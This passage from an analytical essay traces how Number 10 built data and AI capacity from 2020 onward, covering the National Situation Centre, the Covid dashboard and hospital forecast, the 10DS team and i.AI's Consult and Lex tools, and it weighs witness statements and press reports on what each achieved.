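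Brown supports at least the diagnosis. He calls Number 10 "rambling" and "labyrinthine", with few practical meeting rooms of any size, and finds it in some ways surprising that nobody had moved a large part of the office out sooner. In 1958 Harold Macmillan suggested moving out as many staff as possible and using the house mainly as a home. His principal private secretary, Freddie Bishop, and his appointments secretary, David Stephens, wanted the opposite, and Brown describes how officials gently steered him away from the idea. In 2020, if Cummings is right, most officials at least said they agreed with the plan, and the prime minister stopped it.

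### COBR and the National Situation Centre

Cummings also wanted an alternative to COBR for the largest emergencies. He thinks COBR works well for small, familiar crises such as floods and minor terrorist incidents. But ministers and officials discuss the most secret intelligence in the COBR rooms, so nobody may bring in a phone or a laptop, and no outside data gets in. In the pandemic, people needed data that the COBR systems didn't carry. From March 2020 the main Covid meetings took place in the Cabinet room instead, first with officials and advisers at about 8.15 and then with Johnson an hour later. Zoom was installed there, which Cummings regards as a serious security failure.

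That summer he and the Cabinet Secretary started a review of COBR, led by an official, Tom Drew. Cummings wanted a place that could handle both secret and ordinary data in real time. He encouraged the reviewers to bring in outsiders and pointed to his 2019 post on Seeing Rooms. He says he later heard that the review had led to little more than "some TVs on the walls" of a new room, and that Number 10 doesn't use the room.

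He doesn't name the room, but he probably means the National Situation Centre. In March 2021, four months after Cummings left, *PM plans £9m hi-tech 'situation room' in Cabinet Office* (Dunton, 2021) reported plans for a centre with wall-to-wall flatscreens, next to COBR at 70 Whitehall. The location, the screens and the timing all match. The Government Analysis Function's *Data sharing for national crisis response* gives a slightly different account of the centre's origins, tracing it to the Integrated Review, the government's review of defence and foreign policy, and to the lessons of Covid. This fits too, since Cummings listed getting the Integrated Review going among his own projects in January 2020.

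The centre opened in September 2021 and soon had to deal with a fuel shortage. According to BBC News' *Inside the government's secret data room*, it showed which parts of the country were running short, so that tankers with military drivers went to the right places. Analysts can also overlay data sets to see, for instance, which hospitals a natural disaster might put under strain. Staff monitor events around the clock. Officials admitted that they were still working on obtaining and combining data.

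Jarvis (2025), in *National Situation Centre*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, says the centre has mapped or taken in more than 700 data sets. At short notice, it can produce analysis for almost 90% of the risks in the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. Users of a digital version of the register can combine several risks and see which effects would make each other worse. Jarvis says that if a new pandemic emerged, the government could consider complicated combinations of events "in minutes".

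This is much more than televisions on a wall, and it includes something of all three of Victor's kinds of seeing. As Jarvis describes it, though, the register mostly shows what might happen in an emergency, such as a pandemic and a power cut at the same time. Cummings also wanted ministers to compare their own choices, such as closing schools now or in two weeks. For that, the model would also have to include the government's policies and how people respond to them.

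The two sides are largely addressing different questions about whether anyone uses the centre. Cummings's claim is second-hand and concerns Number 10. The BBC's examples show that people in government used the centre, which the Cabinet Office runs, but those examples could all be true even if the prime minister's staff never went in. Jarvis calls the centre an international benchmark for using data in a crisis, but he gives no example of a decision it changed.

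The centre has also become part of COBR, the institution that Cummings wanted an alternative to. Jarvis says it belongs to COBR, and the Cabinet Office's *The Amber Book*, the government's crisis manual, covers it among COBR's meetings and procedures. Five months after the centre opened, two senior officials, Matthew Rycroft and Dominic Wilson, finished a secret review of how the centre of government handles crises. They made 23 recommendations, according to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*. In the text released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they agree with Cummings that the government should depend less on COBR. Their remedies include formally appointing senior officials to lead the response to each crisis, bringing expertise together in one place and treating crisis management as a profession.

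Harding (2026), in *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, reported in November 2026 that emergency planning as a whole was still rated poorly. That assessment covers far more than the National Situation Centre, whose screens could show ministers a crisis in great detail without giving them a rehearsed plan for dealing with it.

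## Data science and AI in Number 10 from 2020

Ben Warner, a physicist turned data scientist, joined Number 10 on 13 December 2019, the day after Johnson won a general election. Warner (2023), in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner*, says that nobody there specialised in science, analysis, data or technology. Number 10 had some officials who worked on policy in those areas and an ordinary IT department, but it had no analysts and could not build its own software. He thought the Treasury and the Cabinet Office had the same gap.

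Cummings had suggested Warner for the job. Warner had worked on the Vote Leave campaign while at a data science company now called Faculty, which his brother Marc runs. Special advisers are normally political appointees, but Warner did not belong to a political party. He was made one mainly because Number 10 could fill such posts quickly.

During his first weeks, the Department for Transport supplied a chart showing exponential growth in future demand for HS2, a planned high-speed railway, and the Cabinet Office approved it for the prime minister. Warner pointed out that the chart had to be wrong, because on that trend everybody in Britain would soon be riding on HS2 or building HS3. A bigger screen would not have corrected the error. Cummings says that catching such errors was a lottery that depended on whether someone like Warner was in the room.

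On 2 January 2020 Cummings advertised on his blog for data scientists, software developers and "weirdos and misfits". The advertisement drew openly on his 2019 post, listing cognitive technologies such as Seeing Rooms among the opportunities that governments were neglecting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) reports that its only tangible result was the hiring of two men, whom Number 10 quickly lost over their views. Several technical leaders also told the Bureau that they had turned down government work, some of them because of Brexit. The people who built a data team came by more conventional routes, such as old connections, loans from other departments and a civil service job advert.

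### The Covid dashboard

When Covid reached Britain, ministers were getting their numbers on printed slides. Marc Warner, whose company had a contract with the NHS, remembers a slide that gave the virus's doubling time as six to seven days when the data showed two or three. If 50 people are in hospital, there will be 400 after 18 days if the number doubles every six days, but 3,200 if it doubles every three.

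According to Cummings, the head of the NHS, Simon Stevens, read out the latest hospital figures from a scrap of paper. Cummings wheeled a whiteboard into the Cabinet room before each meeting, wrote down the numbers as people spoke, and doubled them on his phone to show when the NHS would run out of beds. He calls this "rather pathetic", but it let everyone in the room look a few weeks ahead.

On 16 March the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, replaced its written reports with a dashboard of charts on deaths, infections, health, people's movements, the economy and the public sector. Case (2023), in *Corporate Witness Statement of Simon Case*, dates the interactive version, a website for officials across government, to 24 March.

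Cummings credits the "live dashboard" to Ben Warner, Faculty, the adviser Tom Shinner and several officials. Ben Warner says it took its data from Google spreadsheets that the secretariat's staff updated by hand, and Case says they did this at the end of each day, so the dashboard was not really live at first. Marc Warner thinks the automatic feeds came later, from a store of NHS data that Faculty helped to build and the dashboards connected to it.

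From late summer 2020 until February 2022, officials used the dashboard to brief Johnson and other ministers, often daily. But Harrison (2025), who ran the analysis side of the Covid Taskforce, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the response, describes the interactive version as "unwieldy for live briefing" in *Witness Statement of Robert Harrison*. His team sent round the slides as PDFs before each briefing. So the prime minister was looking at slides again, although with much better numbers, and ministers who wanted to know why a figure had risen still had to ask someone.

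Ben Warner thought the dashboard brought data into discussions but worked badly when a simple number couldn't explain the situation. Ministers received large packs of charts when they needed a short account of what the charts meant and how uncertain the data were. He proposed that analysts maintain a set of brief, up-to-date statements of the evidence on questions such as where people were catching the virus.

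Warner also describes how a chart can mislead. On 29 October 2020 he copied a graph of predicted deaths from a working paper by SPI-M, the government's group of epidemic modellers, into slides arguing for a second lockdown. Two days later Angela McLean, a scientist who worked with the group, told him that, given newer data, the predicted peak was too high. He went into the Cabinet room and told Johnson and his officials that the true peak might be about half the height. He went home believing that nobody would use the graph in public, and later discovered that the press conference had included it. He wishes someone had redrawn it as a shaded band between the highest and lowest predictions.

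The analysis he praises most is also a single chart. As the government tested more people, it was bound to find more cases, even if infections were falling. The Office for National Statistics therefore tested a sample of the population, whether or not they had symptoms. In Warner's notes from September 2020, the estimate rises from one person in 1,000 infected to one in 500 within a week. Johnson used this chart to make decisions. It was so useful because statisticians had collected new data, which no display could have replaced. But it couldn't show where people were catching the virus, so ministers still didn't know which restrictions were working.

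### The hospital forecast

Cummings's best example of a tool that worked is Faculty's forecast for the NHS. He says it predicted demand for beds and oxygen, appeared on the dashboard in the Cabinet room, and helped with decisions in the spring and summer of 2020. He gives four reasons for its success: forecasting hospital demand is a much narrower problem than forecasting the spread of a disease, the data were excellent by about May, the team had the skills and resources it needed, and Number 10 and the NHS both supported it.

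Marc Warner's account of the system supports much of this. The system forecast how many Covid patients each hospital in England would admit and what type of bed they would need. NHS incident directors used it daily, along with other information, to decide when to move patients between hospitals and where to send ventilators. About a thousand staff had access, and they could compare old forecasts with the actual figures to judge how far to trust new ones. Each forecast also came with an explanation. If admissions were rising because the virus was spreading inside a hospital, the remedy was better hygiene, whereas spread in the surrounding area might call for local restrictions.

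The problem was narrow partly because the forecast covered a short period. A senior NHS director says the system helped his team to review the next one or two weeks. Many of the people who would need a bed in that time had already caught the virus, so the forecast depended relatively little on what ministers or the public did next. The short period also made the system less useful to ministers, who could use it to see that hospitals in one region were about to fill up, but not to work out whether closing pubs or closing schools would do more to prevent the next wave.

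The data also took work. Marc Warner gives the example of a patient who enters intensive care at 11pm, after the doctors' rounds. One hospital might count her that day and another the next. Either method is reasonable, but someone who doesn't know which one a hospital uses can mistake a change in counting for a change in the epidemic.

The evidence for the forecast's accuracy is weaker. Marc Warner calls its predictions accurate, but he runs Faculty, the company that made them, and the NHS praise he quotes comes from a Faculty case study. A better test would compare the forecasts with actual admissions and with a simple rule, such as assuming this week's trend will continue. If the simple rule did nearly as well, the NHS would have gained more from the clean data than from the model.

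A failure from the same months suggests that a narrow problem isn't enough for success. Number 10 wanted the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new body in the health department, to trace infections back to the school or workplace where people had caught the virus. Ben Warner thought detecting local hotspots was a relatively simple data task. But the centre was short of technical staff, and he felt it spent too much time on interesting data science and too little on the hotspots. This supports Cummings's third and fourth reasons at least as well as his first.

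The forecast also had users who could act on it, such as incident directors, who could send a ventilator to another hospital the same afternoon. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Johnson wanted a dashboard of detailed NHS performance data in Downing Street, and Stevens resisted, asking what use Johnson would have for it. The question was fair, since a prime minister wouldn't normally make such decisions. Number 10 got a simplified version.

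### A model for ministers to play with

In January 2021, two months after Cummings left, Number 10 asked for a simple model of the epidemic in which ministers and officials could enter their own assumptions and see what happened. The "toy model", as officials called it, was very like one of Victor's dynamic documents. Ben Warner, whom Cummings had hired to bring such skills into Downing Street, opposed it.

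He thought that any model simple enough for ministers would leave out complications that even SPI-M's experts struggled with, and that its results would mislead people. Small changes in an assumption can make a huge difference. In September 2020 the experts had put R, the average number of people each infected person infects, at between 1.2 and 1.5. Starting from 1,000 new infections, after six rounds of transmission:

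at R = 1.2, 1,000 × 1.2⁶ ≈ 3,000 new infections in the sixth round

at R = 1.5, 1,000 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 11,400 new infections in the sixth round

A minister who preferred to keep shops open could choose 1.2 and feel that the model supported his view. Warner wanted McLean or another modeller to talk people through the results instead.

The Joint Biosecurity Centre built the model anyway. Warner was repeatedly assured that nobody would use it to make decisions, but it seemed to him that people did. McLean checked its quality, and then Treasury analysts changed it. Victor hopes readers will adapt models in this way, but McLean worried because the Treasury's version was no longer the one she had checked. Warner thought the Treasury had too few people with the right skills, and he stresses that he isn't accusing officials of deliberately misleading the chancellor.

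The request for a model covering both the economy and the epidemic was reasonable, because ministers had to weigh jobs against infections. Ben Warner says that economic modelling was the biggest absence throughout the pandemic. Marc Warner helped recruit data scientists from Goldman Sachs to add an economic model to an Oxford simulation of the epidemic, but he doesn't believe it was widely used. The combined model could still have given ministers false confidence. In *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner (Module 9)* (2025), Ben Warner says he feared that people would put too much trust in models that combined two subjects, each hard to forecast on its own.

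### 10DS

Warner started 10DS, the Number 10 data science team, with borrowed staff. In March 2020 he asked the prime minister's implementation unit to lend him Ben Henshall. The Centre for Science and Policy calls Henshall a co-founder of the team (*Ben Henshall*). In about May, Warner and Cummings agreed that Warner would spend less time on Covid and more on 10DS. Cummings describes this as rebooting work that had begun in January. Cummings pressed for the team to be created, and Warner did most of the work of building it.

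By June, Warner had decided that a permanent civil servant should run the team, because otherwise officials would not rely on it or expect it to last. Number 10 advertised the post in July and appointed Laura Gilbert in September. Warner then stepped back so that she could follow her own plans, and he left Downing Street the following May. Gilbert ran 10DS until January 2025.

The advertisement worried Lewis Lloyd of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall. In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, he pointed out that a clever team in Downing Street would still depend on departments' poor data and old computer systems. The information for applicants also left out ethics. And 10DS was supposed to "challenge" departments, although people tend to take criticism better from someone in their own group.

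In October 2020 the contact-tracing service temporarily lost more than 10,000 Covid cases because it was using Excel spreadsheets. Someone had explicitly warned Number 10 about this risk months earlier. Warner tried several ways to make it easier for departments to share data, but says most of them had less effect than he had hoped.

10DS partly addressed Lloyd's last point by lending people to other teams. Henshall helped the Civil Contingencies Secretariat with the dashboard, and Catherine Cutts, a data scientist on loan from the private sector, worked with the Covid Taskforce's analysts. This probably explains why accounts of the team's record differ. Case says that 10DS's specific work on Covid was "only to repackage data streams" from the existing dashboard into a broader one on the prime minister's priorities. Cummings says he relied on the team's work that autumn, and Harrison calls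 Warner and Gilbert key members of the analytical effort. Case seems to be counting only what 10DS produced under its own name, whereas the others include the work its people did elsewhere.

Under Gilbert, the team's job was to give Number 10 quick analysis and build prototypes. The team also trained other officials through Evidence House, where, according to AI Engineer, civil servants learn practical coding, data science and AI skills. Training fits Boyd's order of priority (people, then ideas, then machines) better than a wall of screens does. An official who has learned to build a small model is more likely to notice what is missing from someone else's.

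In his 2023 evidence, Cummings said "we made serious progress with 10ds", but that most of the reform begun in summer 2020 had since stopped or gone into reverse. Computer Weekly's *How to stop data from driving government mad* reports that an Institute for Government commission found Number 10 was still underpowered, particularly in data analysis.

The team has nevertheless outlasted Cummings's time in Downing Street by more than five years and served four prime ministers. In February 2026 the Government Recruitment Service's *Senior Data Scientist* (2026) advertised a permanent post in 10DS at up to £107,302 a year, and Jobsgopublic's *No10 Data Scientist / Economist* advertised another vacancy that summer. The Bureau concluded in November 2020 that Cummings's plans "had come to naught". That may be true of the grander plans, but 10DS is a clear exception.

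### i.AI and its tools

In 2023 Number 10 created the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, or i.AI, to build AI tools for public services. AI Engineer's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)* describes two of these tools.

Consult helps officials read the responses to public consultations. It identifies themes and matches each response to them, so that analysts can spend their time on what the responses mean. Suppose 10,000 people write to a city about a road charge, and Consult finds that 3,000 of them mention traffic in residential streets. That would be useful, especially if the city's own model left those streets out. But one of the 3,000 may be a paramedic explaining that the new traffic will block the route to the hospital, and analysts could miss her point if they looked only at the total. In a fair test, at least two teams of analysts would sort a sample of responses without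 seeing the tool's answers, since people also disagree about what a response means. Departments had to join a waiting list for Consult in 2026, and i.AI planned to offer it across government in 2027.

Lex is an index of legislation, explanatory notes, amendments and case law. AI models and other software can search it through a standard connection called MCP. An official can therefore have an AI assistant look up the text of a law, which is safer than relying on the model's training. The official would still need to check that the assistant had found every relevant amendment and interpreted it correctly.

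Both tools help officials get through large amounts of text, but neither shows a minister what would happen if she changed a policy, which was the main subject of Cummings's 2019 post. His influence on 10DS is well documented. He brought in its founder and pushed for the team. His link to i.AI is indirect, because Number 10 set it up three years after he left, when 10DS was already there. By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, any government would also have had reason to look for uses of AI.

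Some later projects resemble Cummings's. In April 2025 a new unit of "disruptors and innovators" started work in Downing Street, after Keir Starmer's chief of staff ran a competition for ideas about AI. Sylvester (2025), in *Robots at No 10*, called the unit's mission "Cummings-esque". The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that anyone was following his post, because governments have long wanted to bring clever outsiders into Whitehall.

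i.AI has since moved away from Number 10. It became part of the Government Digital Service in January 2025, as the government's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* records, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By July 2026 it had about 60 staff, most of them from outside the civil service, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us*. The government also created the post of chief AI officer to oversee the digital service's AI teams, and gave it to Kalbir Sohi, who came from Spotify, as the Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* reports.

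That summer the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and shared out its functions. In a statement quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, his government argued that technology was not a separate sector. Critics feared that nobody would be clearly responsible for technology, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT*. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce. Matthews (2026) says in *10 Things at Number 10*, an article for a technology trade show, that AI decisions now go through the centre of government. This is closer to what Cummings wanted, although a taskforce that directs AI policy does not necessarily give the prime minister better tools for making decisions.

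### Secrecy and "tech solutionism"

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What now for Downing Street’s data revolution?* (2020) criticised how little the public could find out about any of this. Palantir, an American data company, and Faculty had won contracts for the NHS data store without the usual transparency, because of the pandemic. A leaked plan proposed changing the civil service's default from data protection to data sharing. Gavin Freeguard of the Institute for Government told the Bureau that people needed to know what data the government was using, who was using it and why.

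Marc Warner replies that Faculty won its NHS contract in open competition. The competition was in December 2019, before the pandemic, and Faculty signed in February. He also told officials about his relationship to Ben, informally when he started and formally on 1 April. But the contract was originally for building up the NHS's AI skills, and the Covid work was added later. So the competition may have been fair, but the public can't learn much from it about the Covid work.

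Cummings says that the dashboard used no personal data and that Faculty received none. He blames false stories about this for adding to public suspicion of vaccines and the contact-tracing app. If he is right about the data, the obvious way to prevent those stories was to publish a clear description of it at the time. He largely agrees with his critics about models, and told the inquiry that the government should publish all the code and data behind any complex model it uses for decisions in a pandemic.

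Freeguard also objected to "tech solutionism", the practice of starting with data and looking for problems it might solve. Ben Warner made much the same complaint about the Joint Biosecurity Centre's interesting projects. The hospital forecast is a good counterexample, because the NHS already knew it might run out of beds and needed to know where.

Five years later, the statistics regulator was still asking Number 10 to be more open. Young (2025), in *Transparency and a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*, asked it to commit publicly to the official standards for using data, which include quoting only analysis that the public can see. She also wanted better training for special advisers and suggested that Number 10 might appoint a chief statistician. Early in 2026 her colleague Ed Humpherson wrote to Henshall, who was still at 10DS, and welcomed that he had set up training for the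 advisers, become Number 10's chief analyst and started meeting the government's senior statisticians more often. Humpherson did not list a public commitment to the standards among these steps.
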